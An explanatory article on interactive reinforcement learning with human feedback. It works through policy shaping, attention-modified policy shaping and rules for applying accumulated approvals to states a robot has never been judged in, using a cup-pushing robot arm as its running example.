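# Using accumulated human approval to guide robot exploration in unseen states

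## The problem: a new situation and nobody watching

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot or program) learns by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually comes to favour actions that lead to high scores. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person also watches and judges the actions, for instance by pressing one button after a good action and another after a bad one. A robot that stores these judgements has a record of accumulated approval, which it can consult after the person has left and can try to apply to situations the person never judged.

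Household robots are a common motivation for this work. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that arrives in a home with general training and must then learn where its owners want things stored and which behaviour they want it to avoid. The owners can watch it at first, but not indefinitely, so sooner or later it will meet a new situation while nobody is in the room.

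### The cup and the table

The small task in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, shows most of the difficulty. A robot arm pushes a cup across a table divided into a grid of 6 by 8 squares. The cup starts on square (2,1), counting from zero, and the goal is square (5,3), on what we'll call the east edge of the table. At each step the arm can push the cup one square north, south, east or west, or end the attempt. The robot earns 100 points for reaching the goal square, loses 125 if the cup falls off the table, and loses 1 for every other step, so short routes score better than long ones.

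Kessler Faulkner and colleagues chose a goal on the edge because a robot learning from the scores alone will avoid the edges, where falls happen. A person standing beside the table can see that the cup should go on this one stretch of edge.

Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, defines it by four parts, which are a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function. A state is the agent's situation as the agent represents it, which here is the square under the cup. The reward function gives the expected environmental reward for each action in each state. This reward is a score that comes from the task itself, not from anybody's opinion. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, since a cup on a real table sometimes catches and stays where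 it was. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the cup got there. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

### Learning from scores

The cup-pushing robot uses Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. For every state *s* and action *a*, the robot stores Q(*s*,*a*), its estimate of the total future reward if it takes *a* now and acts as well as possible afterwards. It multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, set to 0.9 in the cup task, once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The best first push from the start square is then worth about 62 points, the discounted sum of four pushes at −1 and a fifth at +100.

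The robot does not know this at the outset. All its Q-values might start at zero, and after each step it corrects one of them:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s'* is the state the robot is now in, and the term with "max" is the best Q-value available from there. The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence, and the learning rate α, here 0.1, is the fraction of that gap the robot closes. The first time the arm pushes the cup onto the goal, the Q-value of that last push rises from 0 to 10. The earlier pushes each earned a reward of −1 and led to nothing of known value, so their Q-values fall to −0.1. On a second run along the same squares, the Q-value of the next-to-last push rises to 0.71, because that push now leads to a square with a known good action. Each further run along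 this route extends the effect of the goal's reward back by one more square.

A robot that always took the action with the highest Q-value might settle on a poor route and never find a better one. The simplest remedy is to act at random some fixed share of the time, but, as Kaelbling and colleagues object, such a robot is as likely to experiment with a hopeless action as with a promising one. Boltzmann exploration ties the chance of each action to its value:

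$$\Pr(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

The number τ is the temperature. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two actions whose estimated values are 4 and 6. The agent takes the better action 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5, and 55% at 10, which is close to chance. Programmers usually lower the temperature as learning proceeds, according to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The cup-pushing robot's temperature starts at 0.5 and falls by 1% with each attempt, reaching about 0.18 after a hundred.

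The temperature has no effect where the Q-values are equal. On a square that the robot has never visited, all five values are still zero, so each action has a probability of one in five. One of these actions drops the cup if the square is on an edge, and two do if it is in a corner.

### What a person can add

People can supply information that the scores lack, and the form in which they supply it determines how far it reaches.

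The simplest form of feedback is an approval or disapproval, a person's judgement that an action was good or bad. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call this critique. The person watches one piece of behaviour and judges it on its own. When the piece is a single push, the judgement concerns one action in one state. An approval for pushing the cup east from (3,3) gives the robot no information about (3,4) unless it has some other reason to treat the two squares alike. Adding approvals up is also complicated, because people generally judge an action against the robot's current policy, without stating that baseline. They may approve of a clumsy detour in the first hour and disapprove of it in the tenth, so summing the two judgements mixes two standards.

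With a comparison, the person sees two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. The person does not need to hold a fixed standard, but each answer carries little information. If the person prefers one route to the goal over another, the answer does not show which push made the difference, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a model trained on comparisons may attribute the preference to an irrelevant feature. A comparison applies directly only to states on the two routes. To use the answers elsewhere, a programmer can fit a scoring function that agrees with them, and the robot can then apply that function in any state, though the resulting scores may be wrong.

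*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as an example of the best behaviour, given without reference to any particular attempt by the agent. A demonstration can therefore cover states the robot has never reached. Someone who slides the cup from start to goal by a shortest route shows the robot five pushes and six squares, which leaves 42 squares without an example. The robot could try to infer the route's purpose and work out what to do in the other squares, but demonstrations do not in general identify a single purpose. The same five pushes fit both "reach this square" and "reach the east edge".

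In an intervention, a person takes over the arm or presses an emergency stop while the robot is moving. Both mark the behaviour as bad, but only a takeover shows an alternative. Because the person acts before the accident, the robot gains evidence about an outcome it never experiences. For example, a hand that blocks the arm at the east edge warns the robot about the fall before a cup breaks. The outcome without the intervention remains an estimate, however, and the method works only while somebody is present.

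Approvals are the narrowest of the four, but they are easy to collect. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) found in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers can collect ratings and preferences fairly easily through a screen, while demonstrations need richer input, such as cameras or force sensors, and more processing. A robot is therefore likely to end up with many approvals, each about one small thing.

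### Unseen states

A state is unseen if no person has judged any of the robot's actions there, even if the robot has visited it many times alone.

For the cup table, the robot can keep two lookup tables, each with a row for each of the 48 squares and a column for each of the five actions. One holds Q-values, and the other holds counts of approvals and disapprovals. A state is unseen if its row in the second table is empty, even if its row in the first is full. Judgements about the other 47 squares don't change that row, because the table stores each row separately.

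Tables suit only very small worlds. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that in larger worlds, tables need an impractical amount of memory and make poor use of experience. A second cup on the same table raises the number of states from 48 to 2,256, if two cups cannot share a square. Camera images allow far more states, since even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 dots has about 10^30 variants. A change in the afternoon light is enough to give the robot an image it has never received before, even if the cup has not moved. For a robot that treats the camera image as its state, nearly every state is new. Checking for an empty row is then useless, and the robot can only measure how closely the current image resembles images from moments when somebody gave approval.

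To measure resemblance, programmers commonly use an encoder, a trained function φ that turns an image into a much shorter list of numbers called an embedding. They can then compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(s,s') = \frac{\phi(s)\cdot\phi(s')}{\|\phi(s)\|\,\|\phi(s')\|}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and lower the more they diverge. (Murphy uses this measure to compare an image with a goal written in words; it serves equally well for two images.)

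Resemblance can mislead a robot in two ways. First, different places can produce the same image. A robot facing a door may not know which of several doors in the building it is, and each may call for a different action. Similarly, a close-up of the cup beside a bare edge might show the east or the west side of the table, and pushing the cup east is harmless on one side but makes it fall on the other. Second, similar states can call for different actions even when the robot knows exactly where it is. According to Kaelbling and colleagues, similar states can usually be expected to have roughly the same values and the same best actions, provided that the state space is large and smooth. The space is not smooth between the neighbouring squares (4,2) and (5,2). Pushing the cup east from (4,2) is a sensible step towards the goal, but the same push from (5,2) breaks it. Local generalization, the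 assumption that what a mentor would do in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state, therefore fails between these two squares.

### Irreversible errors and absent supervisors

Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain, in order to learn. Q-learning depends heavily on it. The proof that its estimates converge to the true values assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. On the cup table, 28 of the 240 combinations of square and action push the cup over the edge, so an agent meeting this assumption would repeatedly break cups on all four sides of the table.

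In a simulation this hardly matters, since the robot loses 125 points for a fall and a new cup appears. The update rule does not treat irreversible errors, which no later action can repair, differently from other errors. The designer instead assigns them a large penalty, which the robot discovers by incurring it. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) state in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that a robot learning without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. Safe exploration methods are meant to let a robot investigate a new environment without harming itself or anything around it, including people. Some of the methods that Gu and colleagues review require a set of states already known to be safe, while others require an accurate model of the robot or a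 cautious initial policy. Past approvals could also provide such advance knowledge, without requiring any engineering from the people who give them.

One alternative is to let the robot explore only while a person watches, ready to stop it, but this takes a lot of time. Kaelbling and colleagues report that Q-learning needed 531,000 steps to settle in a maze of 3,277 squares. At five seconds a push, that many steps would take about 737 hours of watching, or 92 eight-hour days, for a single task that is simple compared with those in a kitchen. If the person must also score every action, the robot has to wait for each score, and people find it hard to give numerical scores consistently. Gu and colleagues describe the human labour required for complex real-world applications as prohibitive.

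A robot that stops learning whenever its supervisor leaves wastes most of its time. But Kessler Faulkner and colleagues give the example of a robot putting away cups, which would likely leave broken glass all over the kitchen if it kept exploring as usual while alone. They suggest that the robot put the cups away in a trusted but inefficient way when alone and experiment only when someone is present. Their method, attention-modified policy shaping, is based on this idea.

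To extend that idea to unseen states, a robot has to do three things. While people are present, it must record their judgements, along with the state and action each one concerned. When it reaches a state where nobody has judged anything, it must carry judgements over from other states, using neighbouring squares, a measure of similarity or a trained model. Then it must act on the result, with a fallback for when the record supports no action. The second step can make the robot do worse than it would with no record. Suppose people have approved of pushing the cup east from (2,2), (3,2) and (4,2), and the cup is now on (5,2), where the robot has never been and nobody has judged a push. With an empty row of Q-values and no approvals to draw on, the robot would push the cup off the table one time in five. If it copies the approvals from the three squares to the west, that push becomes its first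 choice.

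## Counting approvals state by state

Before a robot can apply approvals to a new state, it needs a rule for using them in the state where a person gave them. The cup-pushing robot uses policy shaping, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in their 2013 paper *Policy Shaping*.

Most earlier researchers turned each judgement into points, such as +1 for an approval and −1 for a disapproval, and added them to the environmental reward. In this approach, called reward shaping, the programmer must decide how many points an approval is worth, and a poor choice can distort the task. In one of Griffith and colleagues' test games, an agent that received more than one point per approval could loop endlessly when the feedback was rare or unreliable. Policy shaping instead treats each judgement as evidence about whether the action is right in that state.

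### From judgements to a probability

The robot keeps a count *D* for every action in every state, equal to approvals minus disapprovals. The programmer supplies an estimate *C* of the teacher's accuracy, the probability that any one judgement is correct. A teacher with *C* = 1 is never wrong, and one with *C* = 0.5 is no more accurate than chance. Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the right answer, and that errors arise between what the teacher means and what the robot registers.

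The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose people have approved of an action *u* times and disapproved of it *v* times. If the action is good, every approval was correct and every disapproval was a mistake, so the probability of this record is proportional to *C*<sup>*u*</sup>(1−*C*)<sup>*v*</sup>. If the action is bad, the approvals were the mistakes, and the probability is proportional to *C*<sup>*v*</sup>(1−*C*)<sup>*u*</sup>. Before anybody presses a button, the robot considers both possibilities equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives

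$$\Pr(\text{good} \mid u,v) = \frac{C^{u}(1-C)^{v}}{C^{u}(1-C)^{v} + C^{v}(1-C)^{u}}$$

Dividing the top and the bottom by *C*<sup>*v*</sup>(1−*C*)<sup>*v*</sup> leaves only the difference *D* = *u* − *v*:

$$\Pr(\text{good} \mid D) = \frac{C^{D}}{C^{D} + (1-C)^{D}}$$

With *C* = 0.9, one approval makes the probability 0.9, two make it 0.988, and one disapproval makes it 0.1. An action with no judgements gets 0.5, as does one with five approvals and five disapprovals, so the robot cannot distinguish an action nobody has judged from one that people disagree about.

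Multiplying the *C*s together is valid only if the judgements are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the action is good, one wrong judgement doesn't make the next more likely to be wrong. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, who tested the method in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), call this assumption an approximation, because a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Ten mistaken approvals in a row produce odds of 9<sup>10</sup>, or about 3.5 billion to one, in favour of a bad action, but if all ten come from the same misunderstanding, they are hardly better evidence than the first.

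A referee of the 2013 paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, objected that counting the labels still converts them into values. This is fair as a point about arithmetic, but *D* has a fixed meaning, since each additional approval multiplies the odds that the action is good by *C*/(1−*C*), and the programmer has to estimate only the teacher's reliability. A review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), classes policy shaping as guidance that acts on the policy, in contrast to methods such as TAMER, in which a prediction of human approval replaces the task's reward.

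### Combining approvals with Q-values

The robot's Q-values already give it a Boltzmann probability for each action, written Pr<sub>q</sub> below. Policy shaping multiplies this by the probability from the counts, Pr<sub>c</sub>, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\Pr(a \mid s) = \frac{\Pr_q(a \mid s)\,\Pr_c(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b} \Pr_q(b \mid s)\,\Pr_c(b \mid s)}$$

Griffith and colleagues justify the product by noting that multiplication is the optimal way to combine two conditionally independent sources of evidence. Their agent used a version of Q-learning that stores a probability distribution for each Q-value, and it used these distributions to estimate the chance that each action was best. The later experiments use Boltzmann probabilities, which are a rule for exploring and not an estimate of that chance, so the justification fits them only loosely.

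Suppose a state has four actions with equal Q-values, and *C* is 0.9. A person has approved of the first action once, disapproved of the second once, and not judged the other two.

| Action | Count *D* | Weight from the formula | Probability | Probability if only one action can be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Second | −1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Third | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
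| Fourth | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The last column comes from a stricter formula, which Griffith and colleagues used in their own experiments. It assumes that each state has exactly one right action, so that approval of one action counts against all the others. The weight of action *a* is then

$$C^{D_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{b \neq a} D_b}$$

The cup table does not satisfy that assumption. From the start square, a push east and a push towards the goal's row both lie on a shortest route, and a sensible person would approve of either. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues therefore had good reason to use the simpler formula, but it makes approvals weak. An approved action's weight can never exceed 1 and an unjudged action keeps its weight of 0.5, so when Q-values are equal, no number of approvals can make an action more than twice as likely as an unjudged one. On a square with five actions, only one of them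 approved, the robot takes that action 31% of the time after one approval and never more than a third of the time after further approvals. Disapprovals are stronger because they can push a weight close to 0. One disapproval of pushing the cup east from (5,2) cuts the chance of that fall from 20% to about 5%.

Differences in Q-values soon outweigh either kind of judgement. At the cup robot's starting temperature of 0.5, an unjudged action is as likely to be chosen as a once-approved one if its Q-value is only 0.3 higher. Differences that large arise quickly in a task that gives 100 points for success. Approvals therefore guide the robot mainly at the beginning, in states where it has learned little from the scores.

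### Simulated and human teachers

The original tests used a program in place of a person. Griffith and colleagues labelled the right action in every state of two small games, and the program gave judgements at a frequency and accuracy they chose. One game was a version of Pac-Man on a 5-by-5 grid, with two food pellets and one ghost. The other was a version of Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road with two cars and two water hazards. The researchers compared policy shaping with reward shaping and with two methods that use points to alter the choice of action.

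When the program judged every action without error, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best rival method scored 0.58 and 0.16. Scores are fractions of the maximum possible reward, with zero set at the level of an agent without feedback. When the program judged half the actions with 80% accuracy, policy shaping's scores fell to 0.13 and 0.22, and two of the three rival methods did better in Pac-Man.

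Programmers rarely know a teacher's accuracy, so Griffith and colleagues also tried wrong values of *C* with a teacher who was right 80% of the time. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent learned barely faster than it would have without a teacher. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both games, but they warn that overestimating *C* can leave the agent with a poor policy, especially when feedback is scarce. When *C* is 1, a single mistaken disapproval rules out an action, and the teacher can't correct the mistake because the agent never repeats the action.

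Cederborg and colleagues replaced the program with 26 volunteers. Each watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. They all judged the same actions, so any difference in the results came from the teachers rather than the games they saw. A Q-learning agent then played 1,000 games with each person's record as a fixed guide and *C* set cautiously at 0.7.

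The agent's average score on one board was 462 with human judgements, 444 with a simulated teacher's and 426 with none. On a second board, the scores were 413, 372 and 354. The researchers had expected the simulated teacher to produce the best scores. But its judgements were based on a single winning strategy, and it disapproved of moves that belonged to other winning strategies, while the volunteers accepted several good ones. This is further reason to doubt that each state has exactly one right action.

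About 30% of the time, the volunteers gave no judgement. Agents learned best when they counted each silence as an approval, even when the volunteers had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. Cederborg and colleagues are cautious about this finding because the moves in the videos were better than random play. Agents also learned better from an invented record that approved of every move in the videos than from one that disapproved of every move. A household robot that counts silence as approval will treat everything it does in an empty room as approved, unless it can tell whether somebody is watching.

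A fixed *C* also implies that a teacher is equally reliable in every state. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz give the counterexample of a person who does not know how far a robot's joints can turn, and so may judge well in the middle of the workspace but approve of unsafe movements near its limits. Their algorithm, REPaIR, checks judgements against the environmental reward. For each judged action, the robot records the highest total reward from any attempt that included it. The robot trusts an approval more if that total is high compared with others it has recorded, and a disapproval more if it is low. It keeps the judgements it trusts most, reverses those it trusts least and discards the rest.

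In a simulated sorting task, the researchers varied the share of states with correct feedback from 0% to 100%. At every level, policy shaping with this filter matched or beat more than half of the fixed settings of *C*. But the filter requires a correct environmental reward, and it can assess an action only after the robot has tried it, so it can't prevent a first irreversible error.

### Repeating approved actions when nobody is watching

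Ordinary policy shaping selects actions the same way whether or not a person is watching. With five actions and equal Q-values, an unattended robot would choose an action other than its one approved action more than two thirds of the time. Attention-modified policy shaping (AMPS), which Kessler Faulkner and colleagues published in 2018, changes how the robot selects actions depending on whether a person is watching.

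For each state, the robot keeps one list of actions the teacher has seen and another of actions with more approvals than disapprovals. While the teacher watches, the robot in effect tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to try an action the teacher has not yet seen in that state or repeat an approved one. When the teacher leaves, the robot chooses only from the approved actions, using the product formula if there are several. If the list it needs is empty, it goes back to ordinary policy shaping with all the actions.

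When a square has one approved push, the unattended robot under AMPS makes that push every time. This also makes a mistaken approval more harmful, because the robot repeats the mistake for as long as it is alone. Under ordinary policy shaping, it would try other actions on most visits and might learn from the scores that they are better.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated cup table. Their simulated teacher approved of pushes towards the goal and disapproved of pushes away from it, responding to 90% of the pushes it watched. It was present for 20 of the 100 attempts, in two blocks of ten. Over all 100 attempts, the robot collected an average of 7,024 points with AMPS and 4,878 with ordinary policy shaping, measured as the area under the reward curve. A robot that took a shortest route every time would collect roughly 9,500.

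The 44% advantage fell to 26% when the teacher watched half the time and to 6% when it watched throughout, mostly because ordinary policy shaping improved with more supervision. The AMPS totals stayed between 6,800 and 7,100. Apparently, twenty supervised attempts were enough to give the robot an approved action on most of the squares it visited. This is plausible because the table has only 48 squares and the start and goal never move.

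The researchers describe the behaviour as safer, but total reward measures safety only indirectly. Each fall subtracts 125 points, but the total also rises when the robot finds a shorter route.

The same task with a real arm and real people gave less clear results. Fourteen people took part, but the researchers excluded four because of robot or human error, leaving ten for the analysis. Each person taught a robot that used only one of the two methods. They pressed a "Good" or "Bad" button during the first ten attempts, sat behind a curtain for the next five, came back for four and left the robot alone for one more.

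Over these twenty attempts, the average total was −127 with AMPS and −181 with ordinary policy shaping, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.787). The researchers then continued each robot's learning in simulation, without further feedback, up to attempt 150. AMPS led by 11,491 to 10,103, but this difference was also not statistically significant (*p* = 0.085). With ten people divided between two methods and only six unsupervised attempts each, the study could have detected only a very large effect. The case for AMPS therefore rests on the simulation. In both experiments, the robot also had perfect information about when a person was watching, because the researchers fixed those periods in advance.

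Participants also left most of even a small world unjudged. The table has 240 combinations of square and action, and each participant gave between 47 and 88 judgements. Even if they never judged the same combination twice, at least 152 combinations had no entry for each participant.

AMPS does not help a robot that reaches a square where no action has been approved. Suppose the cup slides further than intended and stops at (5,2), where nobody has judged a push. The robot's list of approved actions is empty, so it returns to ordinary policy shaping. All five counts are 0, so all five weights are 0.5. Equal weights cancel out in the product formula and leave the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged. If the robot has also never visited the square, the risk of a fall is still one in five.

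### Asking for attention

A year later, in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) had the robot call the teacher in such states. In their example, a person watches a robot put away four cups in a row, then turns round to wash the dishes and misses its first attempt with a plate. The robot had already learned to put away cups, but a judgement on the plate would have been useful.

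The new method, Active AMPS, adds a threshold and a waiting time. The robot looks for an action in its current state whose count *D* is at least 1. If it finds one, it carries on without help. If not, it asks for attention, provided that enough actions have passed since its last request. Once the teacher arrives, it chooses between new and approved actions as in AMPS. (The pseudocode printed in the paper has the condition the wrong way round, so that the robot would ask only where it already has an approved action. The explanation in the text, which the description here follows, fits the results.)

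A threshold of 1 keeps interruptions to a minimum, because a single approval stops the requests in a state. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the method's formula gives that approval a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong. A threshold of 2 would lower the chance to about 1 in 80, but the teacher would have to approve an action at least twice in every state.

The simulated test used a different task, in which the robot sorts four cups of two colours into two boxes. The waiting time was two actions, so the robot could ask at most once every three actions. For comparison, the researchers ran a version of AMPS whose teacher came every third action, whether or not the robot needed help. Over a hundred rounds of sorting, the teacher attended to the Active AMPS robot for 18.7 actions on average and to the comparison robot for 184.7, a reduction of 89.9%. The Active AMPS robot also collected 11%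 more reward.

The saving is this large partly because the task is small. Four cups in two interchangeable pairs can be arranged between two boxes and the table in only 36 ways, and the robot stops asking about an arrangement once it has an approved action for it. In one run of twenty rounds, the robot stopped asking entirely at action 73. A robot that used camera images as its states would keep encountering states without approvals, so the waiting time would be the main limit on its requests.

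Twelve people then tried the method with a real robot. Each had to divide their time between teaching it and copying lists of words by hand at another table. They worked with three versions of the robot in turn. With AMPS, participants chose when to watch. With the other two versions, the robot called them, either at regular intervals or according to the Active AMPS rule.

| | Active AMPS | Calls at regular intervals | AMPS, participant decides |
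|---|---|---|---|
| Actions judged (average) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Words copied (average) | 136 | 120 | 77 |

Participants copied 77.5% more words with Active AMPS than with AMPS. They achieved nearly three quarters of that gain when the robot simply called them at regular intervals, so most of it came from not having to decide when to watch. When the robot instead chose the states in which to ask, participants copied 13% more words than they did with regular calls. Participants did not find any version significantly more annoying than another.

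The study found no difference in how well the robots learned. After the participants had left, the researchers continued the learning in simulation, and the three versions scored 762, 761 and 761. Each robot had taken only twelve actions with each person, after the same 47 actions of earlier training, so a difference had little chance to appear. The experiment supports the claim that Active AMPS saves people time, at least over a quarter of an hour. It provides little evidence about safety, because no error in the sorting task is irreversible. The largest penalty, for announcing that the cups are sorted when they are not, is 10 points.

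Active AMPS only partly closes the gap in AMPS, because during the waiting time a robot in a state without approvals still falls back on ordinary policy shaping. The rule also doesn't depend on how much is at stake. On the cup table, the robot would call for help in the middle, where any push is harmless, and might then have to stay silent two pushes later at the edge. Finally, the teacher judges an action only after the robot has taken it, so a disapproval for pushing the cup off the table comes too late to prevent that push.

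### Supervisors who are busy elsewhere

More recent research still addresses the problem of a part-time supervisor but mostly uses trained models instead of counts. The supervisor also has to do more, taking over the controls or suggesting a route instead of pressing a button.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot to decide when to alert a supervisor as it explores difficult terrain. The model learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and with help. It tends to ask when it predicts little progress alone and a lot with help. Active AMPS has no equivalent of the prediction with help, since it assumes that an answer from the teacher is always worth having.

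Twenty participants supervised a four-legged Spot robot for three ten-minute sessions while also checking the labels on objects it had detected. The trained model issued an average of 10.7 alerts per session, compared with 17.0 for a fixed rule that reacted whenever the robot stopped or made no progress. The robot explored 678 square metres with the trained model, 596 with the fixed rule and 569 without alerts. Participants reported the lowest workload with the trained model, but their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

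Unlike the results for Active AMPS, these show a better outcome for both the robot's task and the person. Jiang and colleagues trained the model entirely on data from simulated tunnels, so it was also working in a place it had never been. What it learned about when to ask carries over to new states, but the person still has to decide what the robot should do. The training rewarded exploring new ground, so the study measures how well the robot recovers from getting stuck, not how well it avoids accidents.

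Other systems apply the idea to several robots at once. In *HELP* (2026), two people supervise twelve learning robots. One stays on the floor to reset the robots and flag any that need help, though a predictive model can also flag them. The other controls the flagged robot remotely through a virtual-reality headset. The robots in *ARMADA* (2025) detect their own failures and call a person. Over two rounds of further training, the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, an earlier system, although ARMADA had started from a higher rate. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains an agent to predict when a supervisor would step in and to ask for help then. The agent needed fewer interventions than the methods it was compared with in a driving simulator and in grid puzzles, but no real people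 took part.

Fewer interventions do not necessarily mean less work for people. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that the time saved on takeovers can go to demonstrations, labels and audits instead. It also argues that human attention is most informative where a robot lacks either a safe action or trustworthy evidence. One of its examples is a state the policy has not been trained on, which Active AMPS detects approximately by checking for an approved action. Another is the moment before an irreversible contact, which the counts cannot identify.

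It is also unsettled whether the robot should request ratings or people should volunteer them. Coroiu and colleagues set out to compare the information gained and the effort involved in each approach, using good-or-bad ratings. They note that a robot needs more of these ratings than of richer kinds of feedback.

Any method that behaves differently under supervision needs a way to detect it. In the Active AMPS study, participants wore a red jacket, and an overhead camera checked for red in front of the robot's table. But someone can stand at the table without watching, and a person supervising several robots will often look away. *Attune* (2026), which presents a tool that records operators' eye movements and asks them afterwards what drew their attention, found that gaze patterns varied in its user study. A detector tuned to one person's habits may therefore misread another's, and a robot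 that wrongly detects supervision will try new actions unsupervised.

### The limits of a table

Counting approvals state by state becomes impractical even in settings much simpler than a kitchen. Griffith and colleagues also tested their method on a larger Frogger grid of 6 by 6 squares with four cars, which has 33,360 states. Policy shaping still helped there, while the three rival methods made almost no difference. But the teacher was a program that had worked out the best action in every state by playing the game over 500 runs of 50,000 rounds each. With five actions in each state, a person would need to make 166,800 judgements to cover every action once. At five seconds per judgement, that would take about 232 hours.

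Counts also require actions that repeat exactly. A robot that pushes a cup one square east can repeat that push, but an arm that moves freely may never make exactly the same movement twice. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) adapts policy shaping to this case. When a person corrects the robot, the method uses the correction to define a set of acceptable actions, then trains the robot's policy to make those actions more likely. The record of approval is then stored in the weights of the trained model, which produces an action in any state, including states where nobody has corrected the robot.

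Kessler Faulkner and colleagues propose a smaller change for robots that keep their tables. They suggest that in a large state space, the robot could use a measure of similarity to choose from actions that people have approved in similar states, which might make it safer in places it has not explored. On the cup table, this measure would have to treat (3,2) and (4,2) as similar and (5,2) as different from both, which the robot could not learn from the counts alone.

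## Carrying approvals over to states nobody has judged

Ishita Sarraf, an undergraduate at Grinnell College, took up this suggestion in 2024 during a ten-week research programme at Tufts University. Elaine Short, one of the three researchers who developed AMPS, supervised the project. *Information Transfer of Actions in Unexplored States using Policy Shaping* (Sarraf and Short, 2024) describes two rules, Best Action and Similarity, that let an unattended robot use approvals from other states. Sarraf's *DREU 2024 Blog* (2024) dates Best Action to the seventh week and the main tests to the eighth, so the study is small, but its rules are simple enough that a reader can work out by hand where they help and where they do harm.

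### Best Action and Similarity

Both rules apply when nobody is watching and the robot is in an unexplored state. Under Best Action, the robot picks the action with the most approvals across all states. If that action is possible in the current state, the robot multiplies its probability from policy shaping's product formula by 1.5. For example, on an unvisited square with four possible pushes, each push starts at 25%. The favoured push rises to 37.5%, and after the four probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%, it has 33% and each of the others has 22%.

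The programmer describes each state's features in advance with a string of binary digits, and the robot considers approvals only from states whose features resemble those of the current one. An action that people approved of in those states gets the same 50% increase. Sarraf and Short do not list the features they used or say how many digits must match.

Their pseudocode instead multiplies the probability by 0.5, which would make the favoured push the least likely of the four, at 14%. Both rules beat AMPS in the tests, so the program probably increased the probability by half. The pseudocode also stops at the first action with any approval, and Sarraf and Short suggest choosing the action with the most approvals as a future improvement. The version they tested may therefore have favoured whichever approved action came first in the program's list.

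A 50% increase makes an action 1.5 times as likely as an unjudged one with the same Q-value. One approval in the state itself makes an action 1.8 times as likely when the teacher's assumed accuracy is 90%, so approval carried over from other states has slightly less effect than a single direct approval. The effect is the same whether the approval comes from one square or forty.

### Results on a grid without hazards

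Sarraf and Short tested the rules on a simulated 7-by-7 grid. The cup started in one corner, (0,0), and the goal was in the opposite corner, (6,6). The robot could push the cup in four directions. It earned 10 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for failing to reach it and 1 for every other step. A program acted as the teacher, approving of pushes in the right direction and disapproving of the opposite. Each run had 50 attempts of up to 40 steps, and the teacher watched the first five attempts and then attempts 20 to 25. The researchers repeated this 15 times for each method.

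The average area under the reward curve was 10.62 for Best Action, 8.04 for Similarity and 1.58 for AMPS. Both new rules differed significantly from AMPS but not from each other. Their standard deviations were large, at 8.99 for Best Action and 7.51 for Similarity. Most of their advantage over AMPS appeared after the teacher's second visit.

These areas seem inconsistent with the scoring. A shortest route takes 12 pushes, eleven at −1 and a last one at +10, so the best possible total for one attempt is −1, as Sarraf and Short state. Fifty attempts could therefore total at most −50, and their average could not exceed −1. Since all three areas are positive, the program must have calculated them in some way the description leaves out. The ranking of the methods may still be right, but the size of the gap has no clear meaning.

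Sarraf and Short also do not make clear what their two new rules outperformed. They write that they did not implement AMPS's rule restricting an unattended robot to approved actions, and used their own two rules in its place. They do not explain what the AMPS robot did when it was alone, as it was in about four fifths of the attempts. If it used ordinary policy shaping, the comparison shows that borrowing approvals is better than not borrowing them, but gives no information about AMPS itself.

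The researchers then ran each method on a Kinova robot arm, with the program still as the teacher. They report where the cup ended up after attempts 7, 22 and 47. With AMPS, it reached the goal only on attempt 22, while the teacher was watching. With either Best Action or Similarity, it reached the goal on both attempts 22 and 47. Sarraf and Short conclude that the robot learned the task with the new rules but not with AMPS. However, a robot that is still exploring can reach or miss the goal by chance on any one attempt.

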